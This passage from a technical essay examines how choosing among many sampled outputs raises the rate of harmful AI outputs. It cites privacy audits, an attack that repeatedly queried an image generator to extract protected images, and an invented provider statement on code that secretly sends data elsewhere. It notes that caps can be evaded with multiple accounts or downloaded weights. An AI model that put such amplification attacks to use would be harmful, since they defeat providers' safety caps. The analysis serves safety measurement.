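Research on private tuning gives some support to this approach. Xiang and colleagues ran a complete tuning procedure many times, sometimes with one extra record in the data, and an attacker tried to tell from the result whether the record had been there. The attacker's success rate gives a minimum for the privacy loss. When each run within the procedure had a loss of at most 1, the general theory's limit for the whole procedure was 1.86. With an extra record designed to be easy to detect, but otherwise ordinary data and scoring, the audits found a loss between 0.54 and 0.88, below the limit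 for a single run. When the researchers also emptied the rest of the dataset and rigged the scoring in the attacker's favour, the audits found about 1.2. Selection seems to have revealed much less in practice than the theory allows.

However, an audit only finds what its attacker can detect. Xiang and colleagues think the gap between their audits and the theory comes from both a loose theoretical bound and an attacker that was probably too weak. A measured amplification factor has the same limitation, because it depends on the harmful answers the testers managed to collect.

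Measurements can also show that amplification is large. *Blameless Users in a Clean Room* describes an attack by Li, Shen and Kawaguchi on an image generator with a version of near access-free protection. They queried it repeatedly and kept the image most similar to a protected one. When they used the original image's caption as the prompt, the attack raised the chance of infringement from 0.40% to 13.64%, a factor of 34. With prompts optimised for the attack, the chance rose from 8.52% to 77.36%.

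A provider can give both the multiplied bound and the measured rate, as Papernot and Steinke suggest for privacy. The bound holds for any selector but may be too large to be useful. The measured rate is more informative but holds only for the selectors and prompts tested.

### A model statement

The capped wording is the most practical for a finished product, because outsiders can check the cap. For the coding assistant with 60 draws, an invented statement might read:

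> For each coding task, our assistant draws at most 60 answers from model M, all from the same prompt. Each call draws four answers and keeps the one that reward model R scores highest. For each result, the assistant makes up to five calls, stopping when the code passes the customer's tests. The user can ask for up to three results and keep one. We enforce this cap on our servers and log every draw, including those that nobody sees. This statement concerns code that secretly sends a customer's data elsewhere. It covers coding requests that people write in English and that reach the model with version 12 of our system prompt. It does not cover requests written by an optimisation program. We last tested the assistant on 1 September 2026. We found no such code in 300,000 single answers, so we are 95% confident that the rate is below one in 100,000 for a single answer. The rate for a delivered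 answer is then below 6 in 10,000, however R and the user choose among the answers. We also ran the whole product on 30,000 new tasks, with testers acting as users, and found no such code. If customers choose as our testers did, we are 95% confident that the rate for delivered answers is below one in 10,000. This statement lapses if we change M, R, the system prompt or the cap.

The statement doesn't mention the demonstrator, because no deployed language model has a certified δ. A provider with one could use H(E) + δ in place of the result for single answers. The test of the whole product could take 1.8 million draws. The rates are averages over the requests the statement covers, so a few unusual requests could have much higher rates.

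No provider can count every draw. One person with ten accounts can draw 600 answers to the same task, which raises the limit from 6 in 10,000 to 6 in 1,000. If several companies host the same model, each sees only its own traffic. People also share answers, and a screenshot that spreads because it is shocking has in effect been selected from the answers of all users.

The largest gap is downloaded weights. Anyone with a copy of a model can run it with no cap and no log, and can train it further. A developer that releases a model's weights can't enforce a cap on those copies, so it can offer only the per-call wording, and only for the model as released.
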